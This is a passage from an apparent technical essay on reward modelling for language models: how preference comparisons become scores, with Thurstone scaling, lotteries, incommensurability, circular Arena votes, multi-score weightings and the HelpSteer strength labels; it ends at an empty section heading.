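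Xing shows that unequal attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the best of three answers beats each of the other two 60% of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, the best answer has 60 + 60 = 120 wins and the middle one has 40 + 88 = 128, so the middle answer gets the highest score.

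The reverse error occurs with faults that everyone notices. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an obvious spelling error with dangerously wrong medical advice. An answer with either fault would lose to a sound answer nearly every time. If both lose 99% of the time, the model scores both 4.6 below the sound answer and so treats the two faults as equally serious. Choice frequency measures how reliably people can tell which answer is better, not how strongly they prefer it, and people can reliably notice even a trivial difference.

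The assumed shape of the noise also matters. Sun and colleagues point out that a normal distribution could be used instead of the logistic one. The table shows the score gap implied by each choice frequency under each distribution, with the gap for 73% set to 1.

| Choice frequency | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
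| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

For moderate frequencies, the choice of noise distribution hardly matters. For the condolence messages, normal noise predicts that C beats B 96% of the time instead of 95%. For very lopsided pairs, the two assumptions differ by a fifth or more, and it would take very many repeated choices to tell which is right. In economics, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) hold in *Time will tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without some assumption about the distribution of the noise. Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose.

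### Fechner, Thurstone and the equally often noticed difference

Psychologists debated using noise as a unit of measurement long before anyone trained a reward model, and the idea has lasted. Gustav Fechner, who published *Elemente der Psychophysik* in 1860, concluded, in Boring's summary, that "sensory magnitude can be measured in terms of sensitivity". On the usual account, Fechner's unit was the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can reliably detect, and all such differences feel equally large. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, dispute this history because neither of Fechner's derivations of the law relating sensation to stimulus uses just noticeable differences.

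Two differences can be about equally hard to detect and still feel unequal in size. People find 100 and 104 grams about as hard to tell apart as 1,000 and 1,040 grams, yet the 40-gram difference feels larger than the 4-gram one, as Woodruff (2002) notes in the course page *October 22, 1850*.

The same principle served for things with no physical scale. The psychologist Edward Thorndike built scales for handwriting and children's drawings on it, and L. L. Thurstone later supplied the theory that Thorndike had not given. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumes that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time somebody looks at it, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution on a psychological scale. The spread of the impressions is the specimen's dispersion. If the impressions of two specimens vary independently, their difference on the scale is

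$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the dispersions and $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of judges who prefer the first specimen. A 71% share, for example, gives 0.55. One specimen serves as the origin and its dispersion serves as the unit, so the scale has no zero of its own and borrows its unit from noise, just like a reward model's. In the simplest version, which Thurstone thought fit only for "rather coarse scaling", all dispersions are equal. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same simplification with a logistic curve.

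Thurstone also criticized that simplification. According to *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, the Fullerton–Cattell theorem, which holds that equally often noticed differences are equal, is probably correct for many simple stimuli but fails when some stimuli are more ambiguous than others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose their dispersions are 2, 3 and 4.5, the second is 2 points better than the first, and the third is 3 points better than the second. The formula predicts that the better specimen will be chosen 71% of the time in both comparisons, though the second gap is 50% larger than the first. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for lifted weights, which look alike and which careful experimenters keep at the same temperature. He thought it "hardly likely" for specimens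 of English composition, which would include a chatbot's answers.

The condolence messages show how this could go wrong. In the example with known degrees, C's lead over A was four times A's lead over B, but choice frequencies of 88% and 73% imply it was only twice as large. Both can be true if C's line of poetry moves some readers and irritates others. Under Thurstone's formula, C's dispersion would have to be almost three times A's, and C would then beat B about 93% of the time. The equal-noise model predicts 95%, so it could take several hundred comparisons of that pair to detect the problem.

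S. S. Stevens, who devised the classification of scales, raised a more basic objection. In *Toward a Resolution of the Fechner-Thurstone Legacy* (1961), he complains that the tradition measures magnitude by leftover noise, "a notion as curious as it seems improbable". Thurstone had an answer of sorts, that the psychological scale is "at best an artificial construct", defined by how judgements fluctuate. That is consistent, but if the scale is defined by how easily people tell things apart, somebody still has to show that it matches what they mean by "much better".

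### When annotators label each pair once

The discussion so far has assumed that we know how often one option is chosen over another. Thurstone assumed that one observer would judge each pair many times, or that many judges would each judge it once. Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Arena, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses come with *N*/2 comparisons, and a single choice between A and B cannot show whether A would win 55 times in 100 or 99 times.

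If a model could give every response its own score, fitting these data would push the gaps between chosen and rejected responses towards infinity. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.007 when it leads by 5, and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always fits better. The same thing happens in a larger set of comparisons whenever some group of responses has won every comparison against the rest. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable.

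Finite gaps come from two other places. One is regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, for example by penalizing large values or ending training early. If the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the gap, the best gap for a single label is about 1.2. With a factor of 0.01, it is about 2.8. Either way, the gap is the same for a spelling slip and for dangerous medical advice, because each pair has one label and the labels are identical.

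The other is generalization from pair to pair. The same weights produce every score, so the scores can't be set independently, and pairs that the network represents similarly get similar gaps. Suppose a dataset contains 100 different pairs in which only one answer has a spelling mistake, and annotators prefer the clean answer in 73 of them. A model that treats these pairs alike will learn a gap of about 1.0, which matches that frequency even though no comparison was repeated. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), standard training depends entirely on this kind of generalization to learn preference strength.

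However, the recovered frequency is an average over a group of pairs. The 73 wins might come from 100 pairs that would each split people 73 to 27, or from 73 pairs where everyone prefers the clean answer and 27 where everyone prefers the other because it is better in some other way. The model could distinguish these cases only if its features differed between the two kinds of pair. Similarly, a model whose only relevant feature is "contains an error" will group trivial errors with fatal ones.

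Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with the right kind of noise contain more information about reward than comparisons without noise. An annotator who never errs picks the better answer every time, whether the difference is tiny or huge, so the choices reveal only the order of the answers. If annotators err more often on close pairs, their error rate also gives some indication of how far apart the answers are.

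### The case for learned differences

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the differences between a network's scores converge to the differences between the true values. Annotators need not repeat any pair, as long as the true value depends smoothly on features that the network can read from the text, because each comparison then provides information about related pairs. Under these assumptions, a reward model's scores form an interval scale, and the gaps between them can represent "slightly better" and "much better".

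The theorem is weakest for lopsided pairs. Its bound on the error in a gap contains the factor 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is close to the choice frequency. This factor is about 5 when *p* is 73% and about 101 when *p* is 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in value. A chain of these comparisons can then measure a large gap.

Related comparisons also partly help with the case of the spelling slip. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe, and there are three answers: a correct one, the same one with a spelling slip, and one that gives a dangerous dose. If the flawless answer beats the one with the slip 99% of the time, and the one with the slip beats the dangerous one 99% of the time, then the answer with the slip scores 4.6 below the flawless one and the dangerous answer scores 9.2 below it. The model therefore learns that the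 dangerous dose is worse, but it penalises the dose only twice as much as the slip, which is far too little. Checking directly that the flawless answer beats the dangerous one 99.99% of the time, as these scores imply, would take tens of thousands of judgements.

The theorem depends on a shared noise level. Sun and colleagues assume the same standard logistic noise for every prompt and every pair, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their own result relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise and on unlimited data. With repeated comparisons, developers can test the assumption by checking whether the score gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Another of Thurstone's examples would fail this test. Two specimens are equally good, but one is easy to judge and the other is hard, and a third specimen is worse and also easy to judge. The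 easy-to-judge good specimen might beat the worse one 92% of the time, and the hard-to-judge one might beat it 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores would then predict that the first good specimen beats the second 79% of the time, but judges would split evenly. Circular choices, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fail the test by a wider margin, and they also raise the separate question of whether a single scale exists.

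Xing shows that scores can pass the test without being on the right scale. If annotators consistently prefer familiar formats, each answer's score becomes its true value plus a bonus for format. The gaps between scores still add up perfectly, but they measure format as well as value.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model may not need meaningful gaps between scores. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. This is correct for choosing among answers to one prompt, but it doesn't extend to training that averages scores over many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that order alone cannot settle every trade-off in that case.

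### Choices between lotteries

Choices between lotteries, whose outcomes have known probabilities, can also yield an interval scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey four axioms, there is a utility function whose average value ranks the lotteries as the person does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a modern statement of the theorem. The function is unique up to the changes that an interval scale permits, so it still sets no threshold for "good", but it determines the relative sizes of differences without relying on anyone's errors. Skalse and colleagues confirm that even perfectly consistent choices determine these relative sizes, provided the options include lotteries.

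The standard gamble applies this to a single outcome. Take the three painkiller answers and give the flawless one a utility of 1 and the dangerous dose a utility of 0. Then offer someone a choice between two chatbots. One always gives the answer with the spelling slip. The other gives the flawless answer with probability $p$ and the dangerous dose otherwise. At the value of $p$ where the person doesn't mind which chatbot they get,

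$$u(\text{slip}) = p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p.$$

If the person would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of the dangerous dose to avoid the slip, then $u(\text{slip})$ is 0.999999, and the slip is a millionth as bad as the dangerous dose. In the score learned from choice frequencies of 99%, it was half as bad.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility rests on strong assumptions. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) lists the axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness requires that a person can rank any two options. Continuity fails for someone who would accept no risk of a dangerous dose, however small, in exchange for better spelling. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

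Real choices are also noisy. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people asked to choose again between the same risky options make the same choice only about 75–85% of the time. Their method sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, then estimates the utilities in between together with the size of the error. Errors make these estimates less precise but don't provide the scale, whereas they do provide it when every option is a plain answer.

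People's tendency to over- or underreact to probabilities is a more awkward problem. *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) measured people's utility for money in four ways. Three gave results with no significant differences. The fourth, which used gambles with a two-thirds chance of the better prize, disagreed with the others when analysed by expected utility. The disagreement disappeared under prospect theory, which replaces the probability $p$ with a weight $w(p)$. A standard gamble then reveals $w(p)$, so a researcher has to know the weighting function to work out a utility, and that function is hard to know for chances of one in a million.

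Even a perfect measurement of this kind might not measure preference strength. Somebody who values the second $100 as much as the first may still refuse a fair bet because they dislike gambling. After some debate, most economists concluded that utility derived from lotteries describes choices under risk and shouldn't be used as a general measure of goodness. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out when this utility can measure preference strength. The main condition is that if two acts have different consequences in only one state of the world, how much better one is than the other must not depend on the consequences they share in the other states. *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* also derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the scales of utility and preference strength to coincide.

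The evidence on whether lottery utilities match strengths of preference is mixed. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports on 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices. If the two measures shared an interval scale, one would be a linear function of the other, but an exponential curve fitted the farmers' answers better. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no systematic difference between the measures, and they argue that earlier studies found a mismatch because they assumed expected utility. Their explanation is plausible, but both studies concern money, and neither result necessarily carries over to the quality of text.

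### Direct comparisons of differences

The most direct way to get a scale with meaningful differences is to ask people which of two improvements is larger. Ragnar Frisch and Franz Alt showed in the 1920s and 1930s that such judgements can yield this kind of scale. Abdellaoui and colleagues give the example of a person who might prefer $10 to nothing more strongly than they prefer $110 to $100. This judgement doesn't require risky options or errors in people's choices.

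A single comparison of gaps leaves the scores largely undetermined. If the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and A, the scores of B, A and C could be 0, 1 and 2.1, or 0, 1 and 100. More comparisons narrow the range. Suppose an annotator can find a series of condolence messages, starting with B and then A, in which each message is better than the last by the same amount. The number of steps from A to C then shows how many times larger the gap between A and C is than the gap between B and A. This method needs messages that are closely enough spaced in quality, and it needs consistent judgements. If the gap from B to A equals the gap from D to E, and the gap from A to C equals the gap from E to F, then the gap from B to C must equal the gap from D to F.

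Kaufmann and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. They note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength of preference is enough to determine a utility function up to a linear transformation. The ranking could come from annotators' explicit judgements or from a proxy such as response time, where a faster choice suggests a stronger preference. A proxy only has to order comparisons correctly within a group where it works the same way, such as one annotator's choices.

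The older objection is that judgements of preference strength rest on introspection. Most economists after the 1930s dismissed them as meaningless because no purchase or other choice could confirm them. However, Abdellaoui and colleagues found that stated strengths of preference agreed with choices under risk, which counts against dismissing them entirely.

An experiment by Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean raises a more specific doubt about whether people report differences in utility. People said how much they would pay to play one gamble instead of another, where each gamble had two equally likely prizes. They offered an average of $44 to play for $74 or $100 instead of $8 or $100, but only $24 to play for $6 or $74 instead of $6 or $8. Both improvements turn an $8 prize into a $74 prize. If people valued a gamble at the average utility of its prizes and reported differences in utility, the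 shared prize would cancel out and they would offer the same amount in both cases. So either they don't report differences in utility, or they don't value gambles by simple averaging. The data don't show which explanation is right, and only the first would count against asking annotators to compare the gaps between plain answers.

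## Value judgements that do not fit on one scale

Using choice frequencies, lotteries or comparisons of gaps to place answers on a scale assumes that a single scale exists. On such a scale, every pair of answers is either ranked or tied, and preferences cannot be circular. But people sometimes refuse to rank a pair, and they sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### The small-improvement test

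Suppose someone shows a chatbot their first short story and asks for an opinion. Answer A lists the story's faults accurately but coldly. Answer B is warm and hardly mentions them. A reader who feels that neither answer is better can test whether they are equally good by adding one friendly sentence to A. The result, A+, is better than A, so it would also have to be better than B if A and B were equally good. A reader who still thinks A+ is no better than B can't consistently hold that A and B are equal, and for that reader the two answers are incommensurable.

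The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to the 1950s, when Leonard Savage hinted at it and R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

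A developer could keep the single score and treat any gap below 1, say, as "no verdict", but this works for only one improvement, not two in a row. If B scores 5, A could score 4.4 and its improved version, A+, could score 5.5, so that A+ clearly beats A while both stay within a point of B. A further version that clearly beats A+ must score at least 6.5, so it also clearly beats B. But a reader might think that a second and a third friendly sentence each clearly improve the cold answer, and still not think it better than the warm one.

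The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but denies that they are incomparable. On Chang's view they are "on a par", which is a fourth way for two things to compare. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A series of sculptors starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with somebody clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This argument has the same form as the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, so anyone who distrusts that reasoning has a reason to distrust Chang's too.

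The difference between parity and incomparability matters for choice. Chang thinks that only a positive relation between options can justify choosing one, so a person may reasonably pick either of two answers that are on a par, but has no objectively rational choice between two that are incomparable. A single score, however, cannot represent either relation.

### Is anything really incomparable?

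Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue that the test never finds a genuine case of incomparability. They claim that whenever a comparative such as "better" or "funnier" applies to two things at all, at least one is at least as good, or as funny, as the other. Part of their evidence is that people infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. If the two papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Yet the inference seems valid, and similar inferences with "beautifully" or "admire" seem just as valid.

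A further argument against incomparability starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the good one is better. Suppose we add friendly sentences to A one at a time until it becomes a good answer. Take the last version that isn't good and the first that is, and suppose B is incomparable with both. If B is good, it is better than the version that isn't. If B isn't good, the good version is better than B. Either way, B is comparable with one of them. Incomparability would therefore have to disappear exactly at the threshold for "good", and again at the thresholds for "very good" and "extremely good". Dorr and colleagues find this incredible, because trading warmth against accuracy is equally difficult on both sides of any such threshold.

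They think these cases are vague instead. When people say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald, they mean that neither description definitely applies. Similarly, "neither answer is better, and they aren't equal" would mean that none of the three relations definitely holds. They also point out that people use "equally good" loosely. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that one of them would then have been ahead if they had taught one more class.

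In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) had already replied to a draft of this paper. They imagine a society in which people stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins then stand neither higher, lower nor equal, and nothing about the case is vague. This shows that a comparative could allow incomparability without vagueness, but not that "better" does. Their other reply, which is more useful here, is that even if ordinary English has no incomparability, a theory of value can define a relation that allows it, provided the relation explains something.

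Comparisons may also be hard because an exact ranking exists but people don't know it. In that case a single score is the right kind of representation, and the problem is in the labels. If the comparisons are vague, there are several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, each with its own complete ranking. If the options are incommensurable, Hájek and Rabinowicz hold that there are several permissible rankings. They acknowledge that someone who favours vagueness could adopt their model and reinterpret the rankings. Both views therefore support using a collection of rankings rather than a single one, so a developer needn't decide between them to choose that representation.

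### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI systems designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices, which are choices between incommensurable options. Such systems usually combine several objectives into a weighted sum. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, adds up terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios, and picks the path with the best total. Comparing two totals always shows one option as better or the two as tied, so the system never identifies a choice as hard.

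The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This doesn't identify hard choices either. Suppose we score the answers about the short story for honesty and kindness, and A gets (9, 2). An answer at (3, 4) is also kept because it is slightly kinder than A, but it is so much less honest that few people would find it hard to choose between them. Pareto optimisation also can't distinguish hard choices from ties. Wang gives the example of three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are Pareto optimal whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

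Looking for choices where a model spreads its probability evenly over the options doesn't help either, because an even spread can also come from a tie or from a lack of information.

Wang concedes that the argument may not apply directly to large language models, which produce text rather than optimise over real options, and which can easily write that a choice is hard. But the reward models used to train them usually reduce the trade-offs to a single number. Wang also doubts that developers could fix this with better labels. Somebody who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have formed a preference only after thinking it over, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Adding an "incommensurable" box to the form would require annotators who can tell incommensurability from indifference and doubt, and Wang thinks only a small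 and unrepresentative group of experts could do that.

This seems too pessimistic about labels. Annotators can take the small-improvement test by answering three questions in ordinary language, comparing A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B, with "neither is better" as a permitted answer. Their answers would at least distinguish incommensurability from an exact tie. They wouldn't rule out that an annotator is merely unsure, so Wang's point holds for that case.

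### Choices that run in a circle

Circular choices create a different problem, because each comparison can have a clear winner. Xing gives an exact test for whether choice frequencies fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Convert each frequency to log-odds, follow any loop of comparisons back to where it started, and add up the log-odds on the way. If scores exist, each log-odds is a difference between two of them, and around a loop everything cancels:

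$$(r_X-r_Y)+(r_Y-r_Z)+(r_Z-r_X)=0.$$

Xing also proves the converse, that if every loop sums to zero and the comparisons link all the items, some set of scores reproduces every frequency exactly.

Suppose answer X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time, and Z beats X 70% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, each 70% preference requires a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. No scores fit all three preferences, because the differences around the loop must sum to zero and these sum to about 2.54. Scores that matched the first two frequencies would predict that X beats Z 84% of the time, but X wins only 30%. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives X, Y and Z the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

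The small-improvement pattern also fails this test if people who can't rank a pair pick at random. Suppose A+ beats A 95% of the time, while A against B and A+ against B are both 50%. The log-odds around the loop sum to log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model puts A+ about 0.66 above B and B about 0.66 above A, so it predicts that A+ beats B 66% of the time. These scores imply that adding one friendly sentence to A is enough to move it above the warm answer, which the readers denied.

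Xing looked for loops in users' votes from Arena. He or she removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a circular part that they can't. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated data where a single set of scores was correct and only sampling noise produced loops. Fewer than one in a hundred simulations reached 4.2%.

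The loops are probably real but small. Using single scores lost about 0.0034 bits of information per Arena vote, or about 0.0013 by Xing's estimate after allowing for noise. In the 70% example the loss is about 0.12 bits, roughly 35 times the uncorrected Arena figure. The votes also mix many users and prompts, which can create loops even if each user is consistent. The test is weak evidence about incommensurability because Xing dropped the 31% of votes that were ties, and people who found two responses incommensurable would most likely have voted for a tie.

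### Several scores and a range of weights

A natural way to represent incommensurability is to score each quality separately and allow more than one way of weighing them. Suppose three answers have these scores for honesty and kindness: A = (9, 2), B = (2, 9) and A+ = (9, 3). Honesty may reasonably have a weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and kindness gets the rest. One answer is better than another only if its weighted total is higher at every permitted weight. The totals change linearly with the weight, so checking 0.3 and 0.7 is enough.

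| Answer | Total with honesty at 0.3 | Total with honesty at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (9, 2) | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| B = (2, 9) | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| A+ = (9, 3) | 4.8 | 7.2 |

A+ has a higher total than A at both ends, so it is better. A and B each have the higher total at one end, so neither is better, and they aren't equal. The same is true of A+ and B, as the small-improvement test requires. By contrast, a single score that weighs the qualities equally gives A and B 5.5 each and A+ 6, which makes A and B equal and A+ better than B.

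The answer at (3, 4) stays on the Pareto list alongside all three of these, because it is kinder than A and A+ and more honest than B. Limiting the weights rules it out, because its totals of 3.7 and 3.3 are below A's at both ends of the weight range. Limiting the weights therefore separates easy choices from hard ones, which Pareto optimisation can't do.

Wang proposes a system of this kind, with several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently and a rule that one option is better only if all the models agree. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang hasn't tested it. It resembles the common practice of training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but the interpretation is different. Treating disagreement as uncertainty assumes that one set of weights is correct and that more information could reveal it. If several sets are permissible,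 the disagreement should remain however much data developers collect. Choosing the range of weights is difficult. If the range is too wide, hardly any answer counts as better than another, and if it narrows to one set of weights, the system is equivalent to using a single score.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list two ways to represent incomplete preferences numerically, which are to give each option several numbers or to give it an interval. In this example, intervals can't rank A+ above A without also ranking it above B. A would get the interval from 4.1 to 6.9, and A+ the interval from 4.8 to 7.2. If "better" requires one interval to lie wholly above the other, A+ is not better than A, because their intervals overlap. If it only requires both ends to be higher, A+ is better than A but also better than B, which has the same interval as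 A. The separate totals avoid this problem because they record which weights produced each number.

Most judgements of degree can still be made with several scores, but some become unsettled. A+ leads A by 0.7 at one end of the range of permitted weights and by 0.3 at the other, so it is slightly better if a slight difference is anything below 1. An answer at (9, 9) is certainly better than A, but its lead ranges from 2.1 to 4.9. If "much better" requires a lead above 3, whether the answer is much better depends on the weights. "Twice as good" is even harder to establish, because the ratio has to be 2 at every permitted weight. "Equally good" rarely applies, because two answers tie at every weight only if they match on both qualities. This is a real drawback if people use the phrase as freely as the hiring committee does.

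A threshold for "good" brings back the objection from Dorr and colleagues. If the threshold is 4.5, A+ is good because it scores above 4.5 at both ends. B scores above 4.5 at only one end, so it isn't good on all the scores. Yet A+ isn't better than B, which seems to break the rule that a good thing is better than one that isn't good. The rule holds if "not good" means below the threshold at every permitted weight. B is then neither good nor not good, so a model needs a third verdict for it, just as one would for a borderline case of a vague word.

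### Preference models without scores

A preference model that takes both answers at once can keep all the frequencies that scores distort. It can output 70% for each step of the loop, or 95%, 50% and 50% for the story answers. But it doesn't give each answer a score that can be compared with a threshold, so it can't represent "good" or "very good" unless developers add a separate output for them. It also can't represent "slightly better" or "much better", because it predicts how often annotators prefer an answer, not how much better they think it is. A model could learn to predict degrees of difference directly if annotators supplied them.

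An output of 50% is also ambiguous. It may mean that the answers are equal, that they are incommensurable, that half the public firmly prefers each, or that annotators missed an important difference. Comparing several outputs can help rule out equality. If A+ beats A 95% of the time but still draws with B, then probably not everyone considers A and B equal. But a divided public would produce the same numbers if one half always chose the honest answer and the other half the kind one. Xing similarly points out that pairwise models may reproduce circular frequencies faithfully, but the frequencies alone are not enough to establish what people would value if they attended to everything relevant.

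### Degrees of commensurability

A unanimity rule treats a pair on which 99 rankings in 100 agree the same as a pair on which they divide evenly. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this misses a difference of degree. People may have no idea whether Einstein or Bach was more of a genius. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and easy over Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz therefore measure how close one thing comes to being better than another by the share of permissible rankings that put it higher. If nearly all do, it is "almost better".

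In the story example, suppose every weight for honesty between 0.3 and 0.7 counts equally. A ranks above B when honesty has more than half the weight, which is 50% of the range. A+ ranks above B when honesty's weight is above 6/13, or about 0.46, which is 60% of the range. If more friendly sentences raise A+'s kindness to 5, the share rises to 84%. A+ is better than B at every weight in the range only when its kindness is above 6. A small improvement therefore raises the share without settling the comparison, which seems closer to how people react than simply calling the two answers incommensurable.

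The figures depend on counting all the weights equally. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more, and say we should choose the measure to fit the value judgements we already accept. That is reasonable for a philosophical model, but then a figure of 60% can't be independent evidence about a pair.

"Almost better" describes how widely the permissible rankings agree that one option is better, so it does not mean "slightly better". An answer that was far ahead on nearly every permissible ranking and just behind on the rest would still be only almost better. Hájek and Rabinowicz use only the order of the options within each ranking, and they note that including strengths of preference would require a more complicated account.

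"Almost better" is also not transitive. Suppose an answer has four drafts, and there are three permissible rankings of them, from best to worst: 3, 2, 1, 4; then 2, 1, 4, 3; then 1, 4, 3, 2. Two of the three rankings put draft 2 above draft 1, a different two put draft 3 above draft 2, and another two put draft 4 above draft 3. But all three put draft 1 above draft 4. If two-thirds is enough for "almost better", each revision is almost better than the draft before it, but the last draft is worse than the first. With a longer series of drafts, this can happen for any required majority short of unanimity.

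The table compares what each structure can represent.

| Judgement | One score | Several scores, all must agree | Pairwise model without scores | Shares of permissible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good", "very good" | Yes, with thresholds | Yes, but unsettled for some answers | No | No |
| "Slightly better", "much better" | Yes, if gaps are meaningful | Yes, where all scores agree on the size | Only if it also predicts degree | No |
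| "Twice as good" | Only on a ratio scale | Only if every score gives that ratio | No | No |
| "Neither better nor equal" | No | Yes | Only indirectly, from several pairs | Yes, by degree |
| Circular choices | No | No | Yes | Only for "almost better" |

### Thick concepts

Philosophers call "good" and "better" thin concepts because they evaluate something without describing it much. "Honest", "kind" and "cruel" are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate together. Calling an answer kind describes how it treats the reader and also counts in its favour. In the story example, A and B both score 5.5 with equal weights, and that score does not show that one answer is honest and cold while the other is warm and evasive. A model with separate scales for honesty and kindness can represent "more honest but less kind", which is often the most informative judgement an annotator can give.

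Some critics think separate scales are still not enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering records what people choose but not why. If somebody puts career before relationships, the ordering is the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. An ordering also can't easily represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or that integrity requires both honesty and courage. Edelman and colleagues want models of value to include these reasons and connections, so that a system could apply a value in a situation nobody has labelled.

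The objection applies to a list of scores as well as to a single one. If B's warmth depends on hiding the truth, some people would say B isn't really kind, so its 9 for kindness depends on its 2 for honesty. A weighted sum treats the two scores as independent. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for this dependence by letting any reasonable way of combining the criteria generate a ranking, but somebody still has to specify how honesty affects kindness, and Edelman and colleagues say this sort of knowledge is missing. They admit that their alternative is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

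A reward model reads the whole answer, and its internal state may well distinguish a kind answer from an honest one before the last layer reduces everything to a number. Later training receives only that number, which doesn't preserve the distinction. Developers could recover some of it by training separate outputs on separate labels.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against each other. They propose that AI systems instead follow the norms of a social role, such as that of a good assistant. Wang replies that such norms can conflict in the same way. A good assistant should be both honest and kind about the short story, but these two norms don't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

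## Studies of people grading how much better one answer is

Models can learn how much better one answer is than another from labels that record the difference, provided people can grade it reliably. According to Whitfill and Slocum, earlier researchers avoided numerical feedback because they feared it would be noisy, hard to compare between people and tiring to give. Some studies have since asked annotators to grade the difference in words, such as "slightly better", and one has asked them to value it in money.

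### The HelpSteer scale

NVIDIA's public HelpSteer data sets record in words how strongly people prefer one response to another. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of responses and said how much better the winner was.

| Label | Number | When annotators should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and neither response is more correct or follows instructions better |
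| Better | 2 | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | 3 | Only one response is correct, or only one follows the instructions, or one is far more readable |

The number is negative if annotators prefer the first response. They can reject both responses as invalid, but they can't declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences. A label is zero only when opposing votes roughly cancel out in the average, so the final labels have seven levels, from −3 to 3.

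These instructions define the levels largely by kinds of fault. A correct answer would be rated "much better" than either an answer with a wrong date or one with a dangerous dose of painkiller, so the scale can't separate a small factual error from a deadly one. Annotators should also prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so "slightly better" sometimes means "equally good, but shorter". As with other grades, the steps between levels may be unequal, though averaging the votes assumes they are equal.

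### How far annotators agree

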